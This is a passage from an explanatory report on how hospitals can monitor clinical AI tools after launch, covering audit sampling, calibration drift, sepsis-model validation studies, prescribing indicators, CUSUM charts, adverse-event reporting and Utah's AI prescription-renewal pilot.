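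*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a similar record, including how the clinician interpreted the output when it materially affected care. The record should let someone reconstruct the case later, without making doctors write notes merely to defend themselves. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that the hospital should keep its own record of the version in use, so that it doesn't have to rely on the supplier to say whether anything changed.

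The log must also include cases in which nothing seemed to happen, such as a risk score that stayed below its threshold. Without these records, nobody can look for the patients the system missed.

### Auditing a random sample

Clinicians mostly check the cases they doubt, so a hospital also needs to check some at random. A qualified reviewer examines each sampled case closely enough to decide whether the AI was right, which may mean opening the full record or calling the patient.

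If the reviewer finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. When the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit is:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

For 600 cases without an error, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. A system that makes 20,000 recommendations a year could still make up to 100 errors in that year. If the reviewer finds one error in the 600, the limit rises to about 0.8%.

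The rule holds only if the reviewer notices every error. If she notices only half, the limit for 600 clean cases is 1%. The limit is also much looser for small groups. A group that makes up one patient in twenty would contribute about 30 of the 600 cases, so its error rate could be as high as 10%. To show that a fatal error occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 clean cases, more than most hospitals could check by hand.

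Many hospitals would find it easier to review the cases that clinicians overrode or the system escalated, since somebody has already picked them out. But such a review can't find the errors that everyone accepted. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations. The hospital reviews all 500 that clinicians overrode or the system escalated, and a random one in 20 of the rest:

| Group | Recommendations | Reviewed | AI errors found | Each reviewed case represents | Estimated AI errors |
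|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden or escalated | 500 | 500 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Accepted | 9,500 | 475 | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 975 | 106 | | 220 |

More than half of the AI's errors got past the safeguards, but someone who reviewed only the 500 cases would conclude that the AI made 100 errors and that the safeguards caught them all. The weighted estimate of the error rate is 2.2%, and dividing the 106 errors by the 975 reviewed cases would overstate it as 10.9%.

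Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The number of accepted errors could plausibly be from about 45 to 260, so the hospital would do better to spend more of its reviewers' time on accepted cases and less on overrides.

### Changes in inputs and calibration

A hospital can monitor the data going into a system without waiting for patient outcomes. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal result of 1 becomes 88, and a model that expects the old unit will treat healthy kidneys as failing. A daily check of the average result would reveal the change. A monthly count would show a slower change, such as a rise in missing kidney results from 5% to 20% of patients.

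*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that new devices, coding systems and patterns of disease can change how an unmodified model behaves. A change in inputs is only a reason to investigate, because the model may still be accurate. The model can also become wrong while its inputs stay the same, for example when a new guideline lowers the recommended dose.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model predicts a 20% risk of a complication for each of 500 patients, about 100 of them should have one. If 150 do, the model underestimates the risk. When every patient's risk rises, the model may still rank patients correctly, so its AUROC need not change. But a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% will leave out patients who should qualify. Feng and colleagues used their monitoring method to detect worsening calibration during the pandemic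 in a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery.

Treatment distorts calibration as well. If the hospital acts on the model's predictions and the treatment works, fewer high-risk patients should have the complication than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after launch has changed nothing for patients.

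### Why overrides fall

Override rates are cheap to collect, because software records them automatically. They are also easy to misread. Suppose clinicians overrode 96 of every 1,000 recommendations last year and 57 of every 1,000 this year. Two very different changes could explain the fall:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Last year | This year, if the model improved | This year, if clinicians became less attentive |
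|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 60 | 18 | 30 |
| Right ones overridden | 36 | 39 | 27 |
| All overrides | 96 | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong ones accepted | 40 | 12 | 70 |

The number of accepted errors falls by more than two-thirds with the better model but rises by three-quarters with less attentive clinicians. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a supplier could present either as evidence of growing confidence in its product.

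Blind review can show whether the model has improved or clinicians have become less attentive. The hospital shuffles random cases from last year and this year and gives them to clinicians who don't see the AI's recommendation, the original doctor's decision or the date. They decide what they would have recommended, given the information available at the time. Someone then compares their answers with the AI's, and a second reviewer settles disagreements in which both answers might be reasonable. If the AI's error rate fell from about 10% last year to 3% this year, the model has improved, but if it stayed at 10%, the clinicians have become less attentive.

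About 200 cases from each year would give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 3%. The same review shows how many of the AI's errors the original doctors accepted. The planted errors described earlier measure the doctors' attention directly, but they don't show whether the model has improved.

A rising override rate is just as ambiguous. The model may have got worse, or doctors may be rejecting good advice because of a highly publicised mistake.

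### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records to US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a score from the patient's record every 15 minutes. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

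Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when a patient had sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards gives them little new information.

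Results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a later meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models.

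Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

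The improvement is real, but the 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the new version gives no reliable score that early unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model could not have warned doctors about any of them, it caught only about 42% of sepsis cases there.

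The score threshold that caught 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its nurses far too many alerts.

Clinicians in this study could see the new version's alerts, which may have made it look better than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a test for bacteria in body fluids). An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a case the model predicted. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

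A silent trial avoids this problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one on the new version, covering 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its AUROC under the same broad definition, Sepsis-3, was 0.89, within the range that Wong and colleagues found. But the result depended on which definition the researchers used:

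| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The choice of patients mattered even more. Among those admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. The overall figure is higher partly because 68% of visits were by emergency patients who went home, few of whom had sepsis. A monitoring team that changes its definition or the patients it counts could therefore see a large apparent drift in a model that hasn't changed. Dutta and colleagues kept both fixed, calculated the AUROC every week for more than five months and detected no drift.

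They also found that the scores, read as risks, differed from the actual rate of sepsis by an average of about 5 percentage points. That gap is larger than the sepsis rate itself, which was only 2.9% of visits. The score is useful for ranking patients, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study.

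### Extra difficulties with LLMs

Sepsis models have a version number and produce a score, but an LLM product may keep the same name while its supplier changes the model, the instructions it receives or the documents it searches. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) therefore lists checks on thresholds, calibration and drift for predictive models, and version management, traceable sources and protection against hallucinations for generative ones.

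A contract that requires notice of changes helps, but the hospital should also test for changes it wasn't told about. It can send the system the same 200 questions every week and compare the answers. LLM answers vary even without an update, as they did when Normand and colleagues ran the same NHS records twice. The hospital therefore first has to learn how much variation is normal. If about five answers usually change in medical content and one week 30 do, someone should call the supplier and have a pharmacist check the new answers. The hospital should keep the questions private, because a supplier that knew them could tune its product to them.

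Free text is also harder to score. An answer may name the right drug but give the wrong dose and leave out a blood test, so a single mark of "right" or "wrong" hides which parts were wrong. Reviewers can score the drug, the dose, the warnings and the follow-up separately, and list anything important that is missing. Input drift is also different with free text, because the topics doctors ask about can change. If they start asking about a drug that regulators approved last month, the system may never have seen reliable information about it. A monthly count of question topics would show the change.

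Clinicians can't read thousands of answers a week, so hospitals may use another LLM to grade them. That grader makes mistakes too and, as with drug alerts, false alarms can swamp the result when errors are rare. Suppose it marks 6% of answers as wrong. On a sample that clinicians have also graded, it catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly marks 5% of sound ones. The true error rate is then:

(0.06 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 1.3%

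If the grader wrongly flags only 4% of sound answers, the same calculation gives 2.6%, twice as high. Clinicians would have to check about 1,800 sound answers to know the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point. A smaller sample can still show whether the grader is badly wrong, but it would give only a very rough estimate of the error rate.

The sample that clinicians check must include answers the grader passed. If they check only the answers it marked as wrong, they will find its false alarms but none of the errors it missed. They should also grade each answer before they see the grader's grade, or they may defer to it. The grader is usually a commercial LLM too, and its supplier may update it. A sudden rise in the clinical system's scores may therefore only mean that the grader has become more lenient. Regrading a fixed set of old answers would reveal this.

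Comparing several models can provide a faster warning because the hospital doesn't have to wait for the true diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes using a group of models to estimate how uncertain a radiology tool's finding of a brain bleed is while the clinician is still working on the case. But like any check of one AI by another, this method misses mistakes the models share.

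### How much monitoring hospitals do

Few published accounts describe what happens after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and early testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

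Yesil goes too far in concluding that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". A hospital may have monitored its system without describing this in a paper, and informal oversight would not have counted. Twelve studies also can't represent every hospital that uses AI. Still, a team with a formal monitoring process would have had good reason to mention it.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of US hospitals used AI imaging tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Those figures predate most clinical use of LLMs. In May 2026, Stanford HAI still judged that most radiology AI in use lacked robust monitoring.

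Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the research on specific monitoring methods as sparse and too varied to compare easily, so hospitals have limited evidence on which methods work. A register of AI tools is an easy place to start. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* recommends listing each tool's version, the people responsible for it and the date of its last review, so that a hospital can at least see which tools nobody has checked.

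## Monitoring prescribing patterns and reported harm

Random audits and weekly test questions are designed to find wrong answers, but some AI faults don't produce any answer that a reviewer would call wrong. In a hypothetical example, doctors in a group of clinics give antibiotics to 30% of patients with a sore throat. The clinics then install an AI assistant that recommends antibiotics slightly too often, and the figure rises to 34%. Most sore throats get better without treatment, but many patients have a fever or swollen glands, which makes a prescription defensible. A reviewer who checked any one of the extra prescriptions would probably approve it.

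The doctors would be unlikely to notice either. A doctor who sees five patients with sore throats a week would write about ten more antibiotic prescriptions a year. Across 1,000 such doctors, that is about 10,000 extra courses of antibiotics, with their side effects and contribution to antibiotic resistance. Only counting prescriptions across many patients can reveal the change.

### What to measure

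| Signal | Example of a measure | AI fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing rate by diagnosis | Share of sore throat visits that end with an antibiotic | Advice that favours treatment slightly too often |
| Dose distribution | Share of patients with failing kidneys who get the full dose of enoxaparin | The same standard dose for everyone |
| Dangerous combinations | Share of warfarin patients who also take ibuprofen | Advice based on an incomplete list of medicines |
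| Missing blood tests | Share of methotrexate patients with no recent blood count | Plans that leave out monitoring |
| Failure to stop a drug | Share of patients still on sleeping tablets after four weeks | Renewals that nobody questions |
| Differences between patient groups | Any of the above, split by age, sex, ethnicity or language | A fault that mostly affects one group |

English general practices already use a set of such measures, developed for a programme called PINCER (pharmacist-led information technology intervention). Software searches a practice's records for potentially hazardous prescriptions, and a trained pharmacist discusses the results with the staff. Each indicator is a fraction:

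indicator = patients with the hazard / patients in whom the hazard could arise

Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, can set off asthma attacks, so one measure could be the share of a practice's asthma patients who are prescribed them. A raw count would make a practice look careless just because it has many asthma patients.

These indicators can be used on a very large scale. *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic* calculated 13 of them every month for two years, using the records of 56.8 million NHS patients. They are less useful for rare dangers. *Evaluation of a pharmacist-led actionable audit and feedback intervention*, a study in Salford, selected 12 of 24 indicators and left out those with low prevalence.

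Antibiotic stewardship programmes, which try to limit antibiotics to patients who will benefit, also measure which antibiotics doctors choose. *Changing Empirical Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns Through a Clinical Decision Support System* examined 7,138 respiratory infections treated by 15 Italian paediatricians. The paediatricians prescribed recommended first-line antibiotics more often with software that set out the guidelines, although the increase for amoxicillin was statistically significant only in pneumonia. A hospital that counted only total antibiotic prescriptions could miss a shift towards or away from the recommended drugs.

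An AI tool can also distort an indicator by changing which diagnoses doctors record. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Doctors recorded a depression code in 9% of visits with an AI note-writing tool and in 12% of visits in the same period without any scribe. They prescribed antidepressants in 5% of visits with the tool and 6% without a scribe, a difference that could be due to chance. But dividing the prescriptions by the depression codes gives 62 per 100 with the tool and 52 per 100 without a scribe. A hospital that tracked antidepressants per diagnosis would see an apparent rise even though its doctors were prescribing no more of them, so it should also track prescriptions per visit.

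### How many visits it takes to detect a small change

Suppose the clinics compare the share of sore throat patients given antibiotics before the AI arrived (p₁) with the share afterwards (p₂). To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, they need roughly:

visits in each period = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 30% to 34% takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2244) / 0.0016, or about 2,130 visits in each period, before and after. Clinics with 500 sore throat visits a month would need a little over four months of data from each period. The doctor who sees five sore throats a week would need more than eight years. Detecting a rise of only two points, to 32%, would take about 8,400 visits in each period.

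Splitting the data by patient group can make a fault much easier to find. Suppose the overall rise to 32% comes entirely from a group that makes up a tenth of patients, whose antibiotic rate has jumped from 30% to 50%. About 90 visits by that group in each period would be enough to detect the jump, and the clinics would have those after about 900 visits in all, instead of 8,400.

The formula assumes that every visit is independent, but doctors have habits, and two patients of the same doctor are more likely than two strangers to get the same treatment. When a study compares doctors who have the AI with doctors who don't, it needs to multiply the number of visits by the design effect:

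design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of visits per doctor and r is the correlation between visits to the same doctor. With 100 visits per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the study needs nearly six times as many visits, or about 12,700 in each group. The increase is smaller when the same doctors appear in both periods, because their habits largely cancel out.

A trial in Cambodia shows why comparisons of prescribing rates need to allow for differences between health centres. *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* tested a decision aid at 30 centres with 4,752 feverish patients. Staff prescribed antibiotics to 56.1% of patients at centres with the aid and 60.5% at the others. If the visits had been independent, a gap that large would have arisen by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 trials. Once the researchers allowed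 for differences between centres, the odds of a prescription were 36% lower with the aid, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 80% lower to 99% higher, so the trial could not rule out either a large fall or a large rise.

### Control charts and CUSUM

A hospital can look for a change every month instead of waiting for a fixed number of visits. A control chart plots the monthly rate between two limits, which chance alone should rarely cross:

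limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a usual rate (p) of 30% and 500 visits a month (n), the limits are 23.9% and 36.1%. If the true rate rises to 34%, the monthly figure will cross the upper limit about one month in six, so an alarm will take about six months on average.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up each month's excess. For these clinics, the rule could be:

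new total = old total + antibiotic prescriptions this month − 160, or 0 if the result is negative

The 160 is 32% of 500 visits, halfway between the usual rate and the rise the clinics want to detect. While the true rate is 30%, the total keeps falling back to zero. At 34% it climbs by about 10 a month. The clinics investigate when it passes 30, as in this invented run:

| Month after launch | Antibiotic prescriptions in 500 visits | Rate | CUSUM total |
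|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 33.6% | 8 |
| 2 | 173 | 34.6% | 21 |
| 3 | 165 | 33.0% | 26 |
| 4 | 174 | 34.8% | 40 |

The alarm comes in the fourth month, although no single month crosses the control chart's upper limit. A rise of this size takes about four months to detect on average. If the true rate stayed at exactly 30%, the chart would give a false alarm less than once a century.

No real clinic has such a steady rate, so false alarms will be more common than that. They also become more frequent as charts are added. A hospital with control charts for 13 indicators in five patient groups has 65 charts, and chance alone will set one off about every six months even if nothing changes. The hospital should rank its indicators by how much harm they could reveal and investigate the important ones first.

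### Seasons, guidelines and shortages

Antibiotic prescribing can change after an AI launch for reasons unrelated to the AI. Bacterial throat infections are more common in some months than others. A new guideline may advise treating more patients. Doctors may prescribe other antibiotics during a penicillin shortage, which would look like a fault in the AI's choice of drug.

An interrupted time series allows for a trend that had already begun before the launch. Analysts fit a line to the monthly rates and estimate how it changed:

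expected rate = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since launch

The term "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The existing trend is b, the immediate jump is c and the change in slope is d. If prescribing was already rising by half a point a month, b accounts for that rise, so analysts don't attribute it to the AI. They can also add seasonal terms or, as the Italian researchers did, compare the same winter months in two years.

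A guideline published in the same month as the launch would still look like an effect of the AI. To rule it out, the hospital needs a comparison group that received the guideline but not the AI:

effect of the AI = change in clinics with the AI − change in clinics without it

If prescribing rose from 30% to 34% in clinics with the AI and from 30% to 33% in the others, the AI accounts for about one percentage point of the rise. Detecting a four-point effect by comparing the changes in the two groups requires about 16,800 visits in total, roughly four times as many as the simple before-and-after comparison.

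The Massachusetts data show why monitoring needs a comparison group. Doctors started antidepressants at 88 check-ups in the year before AI scribes arrived and at 52 in a similar number of check-ups with an AI scribe. In visits without a scribe during the later period, the number also fell, to 66. More than half of the drop therefore happened without the AI, and chance could explain the rest.

Comparison clinics must also face the same conditions as the clinics using the AI. If penicillin runs out only in the region where the AI is used, the resulting change in prescribing will still look like an effect of the AI. A dated list of guideline changes, shortages and software updates helps analysts recognise such coincidences.

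In a phased roll-out, clinics still waiting for the tool serve as controls, so no clinic has to be permanently denied it. *Scaling-up a pharmacist-led information technology intervention (PINCER) to reduce hazardous prescribing* used this design in the East Midlands of England, where successive groups of practices joined the programme. If three groups of clinics get an AI tool in January, April and July, and prescribing rises in each group only after its own start date, winter or a new guideline is unlikely to explain the pattern.

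The order in which clinics start can bias the result. In Salford, each practice chose its own start date once a pharmacist was available, so keen or well-organised practices may have gone first. A hospital can avoid this problem by drawing lots to set the order.

### Prescribing with and without an AI tool

Few studies have compared prescribing with and without LLM tools in ordinary care. In one, by Castro and colleagues, the odds that a visit included a depression code, an antidepressant or a mental health referral were 17% lower with an AI scribe than with no scribe, after adjustment for differences between patients (95% confidence interval, 5% to 28% lower). The researchers had expected better notes to lead to more treatment for depression. They suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, as autopilot is thought to have done to pilots.

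The evidence for that explanation is weak. Compared with visits without a scribe, visits with the AI had 157 fewer depression codes but only 42 fewer antidepressant prescriptions, and one more referral. So most of the difference is in what doctors recorded, which may or may not reflect worse care. The study also had no data on the clinicians, and those who adopted the AI early may already have treated depression differently.

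The randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya avoids that problem. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly. But the confidence interval ran from 52% lower odds of correct use with the tool to 55% higher, so a sizeable change in either direction remains possible.

Population data can reveal omissions that chart review misses. In the trial, officers with AI Consult had 12% lower odds of identifying patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (95% confidence interval, 2% to 22%). The trial compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, nobody would have found it by reading individual charts, because a visit for a cough looks complete without a question about diabetes.

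### Trigger events

Rates are a poor way to find rare, severe harm, so a hospital can search its records for trigger events, which often follow a harmful prescription. These include a dose of naloxone (the antidote to opioids), a dangerously high potassium result, and an admission within two weeks of starting a new drug. A pharmacist then reads each flagged record to judge whether a prescribed drug caused the event and whether the prescription was a mistake. Many trigger events have other causes. A patient who needed naloxone may have taken heroin, and one admitted soon after starting a drug may have been getting worse anyway.

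The hospital must then find out whether AI played a part, which it can do only if each prescription records whether the AI gave advice and links to the log described in the previous section. Castro and colleagues could identify visits with an AI scribe only because the notes mentioned the patient's consent to it. If a doctor used the scribe but forgot to note the consent, the visit would have counted as one without AI.

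Missing records of AI use make a dangerous tool look safer. Suppose 5,000 prescriptions written with AI advice lead to 20 trigger events and 5,000 written without it lead to 10, so the AI doubles the rate. If half of the AI-assisted prescriptions carry no record of the AI, the hospital will count 10 events in 2,500 prescriptions with AI and 20 in 7,500 without it. The event rate with AI will then appear to be 1.5 times the rate without it, instead of twice.

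A flag on the prescription also can't identify cases where the AI wrongly left out a drug, because there is no prescription to flag. If a patient with atrial fibrillation has a stroke after the AI failed to suggest a blood thinner, the hospital can link the stroke to the AI only if it recorded the AI's use for the visit as a whole.

Better records let reviewers count benefits as well as harms. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the study of harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics described earlier, covered 1,469 patient records. Reviewers found 67 harmful AI recommendations in the final notes and 118 visits in which a risk in the clinician's first note had fully disappeared by the final version. A search for trigger events would find some of the harm but would miss any harm that was avoided.

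Even when records are perfect, comparing patients whose doctors consulted the AI with other patients can mislead, because doctors may ask it about their most difficult patients, who would have more trigger events anyway. A safer comparison is between all patients in clinics that have the tool and all patients in clinics still waiting for it.

### Incident reports and the proportional reporting ratio

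Clinicians, patients and manufacturers can also report harm to the hospital or a national regulator, and some of these reports are compulsory. Reports can describe problems that nobody thought to measure, but they rarely include how often people used the product, so analysts usually can't calculate a rate of harm.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is a partial solution. It compares the share of a product's reports that mention a particular problem with the share for other products:

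PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the product that mention the problem, and b is the number of its other reports. c and d are the same counts for the comparison products. Suppose 12 of 60 reports about an AI dosing tool mention bleeding, compared with 300 of 6,000 for other dosing software. The PRR is 20% / 5% = 4. A common rule of thumb is to investigate a ratio of at least 2 based on three or more reports.

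The PRR can change even when the amount of harm does not. If users of the tool send another 180 reports about failed logins, bleeding accounts for only 12 of 240 reports and the PRR falls to 1. The ratio can also miss an error that several products share. If the comparison products run on the same LLM and recommend the same wrong dose, their reports of bleeding will rise too.

A larger problem is that many AI errors never become reports about AI. Suppose one of the extra sore throat patients develops severe diarrhoea from the antibiotic. Her doctor may report the drug but is unlikely to suspect the software that suggested it, since the prescription looked reasonable. If the doctor does suspect the software, the form may have nowhere to say so. In device data updated in October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 10,231 uses of the code "Computer Software Problem" and 13,293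 uses of the code for having no appropriate code available.

Finding the reports afterwards is also difficult. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 medical device databases from around the world and found that most did not label which devices use AI. Castro and colleagues point out that note-writing tools do not need formal regulatory review, so these tools can be missing from the databases.

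Some faults don't fit into a report about one patient. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that poor calibration is one of them, because a device that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease isn't necessarily wrong.

### What the FDA's device reports contain

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices that the FDA received between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, so the counts don't prove that the two products were unsafe. Both reports classified as deaths concerned the glucose monitor, and the person who reported the death didn't blame the device in either case.

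The reports often lacked important details. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, so an investigator can't tell whether a model fails at one hospital or everywhere. The date was missing from 32%, and 73% didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general.

Many reports about AI devices have little to do with the AI. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 events. Of these, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Problems with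 how people used the devices made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients.

The manufacturers' codes do not always accurately describe what went wrong. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had GPT-4.1 code 1,841 reports without seeing the manufacturers' choices. People then reviewed a sample of the disagreements, and when they preferred one code for the type of problem, it was GPT-4.1's 74% of the time. For example, a manufacturer had coded faulty ultrasound probes as "poor quality image", which could easily be mistaken for a software fault.

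The reports can't establish what caused an injury either. Reuters describes TruDi, a system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The increase is a reason to investigate, but the reports don't include how many operations used the system in each period. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and TruDi's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury.

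A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of AI devices, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or people may be worse at recognising AI errors.

Recalls support the second explanation to some extent. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. For 22 of the 43, they found neither a report in the FDA's database nor a safety notice in a collection from 18 European countries. They searched by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports.

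Reporting is also unreliable for devices in general. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found adverse events were undercounted by at least 12,000 after the FDA let some companies submit incomplete, inaccurate and late information.

In March 2026, the FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports, which it planned to extend to devices by the end of May. The system publishes reports in real time, so outsiders should be able to spot clusters sooner. But according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the launch did not change what companies must report about devices. Faster publication won't reveal the AI's part in an injury if the original report leaves it out.

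## Utah's AI prescription renewals: a test of reducing human review

Reports of harm arrive slowly and often omit the AI's role, so they are a poor basis for deciding when doctors can stop checking a system's work. Utah is trying to collect better evidence. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that decides whether to approve each renewal. Doctors check every renewal at first and, if the results are good enough, will later check only a sample.

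Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state's Office of AI Policy can temporarily waive some rules so a company can test a new product. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes earlier agreements for a teenage mental health app and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state and the company signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft.

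### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a man has run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. He opens an account on Doctronic's website, and an outside company verifies his identity. He uploads a photo of his pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name on the label is his. Doctronic then looks him up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If he has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

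Next, the AI asks what he takes the drug for, whether it works and whether he has noticed any side effects. It also asks about his other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests he should have had. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must refer the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complicated or the drug may be causing harm. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

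The man can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Medical Economics (2026) reports that each renewal costs $4 and that patients the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician.

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, and that both need blood tests for safe use.

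The list also includes hydralazine and hydroxyzine, the two drugs whose names were confused in the earlier example. The question about what the drug is for is a useful check, because a patient who tells the AI she takes hydralazine for itching would expose the mix-up.

### How quickly review decreases

The agreement reduces review in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
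| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Other accounts differ from the signed agreement. Medical Economics and the law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, put the first stage at 250 renewals in each drug class, while the agreement counts patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only a 10% sample in the second stage, but the agreement requires a review of every decision in that stage. The state may have changed the plan since signing, because the agreement lets the Office's director approve amendments in writing.

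If "class" means the nine classes on the drug list, doctors would have to review 2,250 renewals before they take effect, instead of the renewals for 250 patients.

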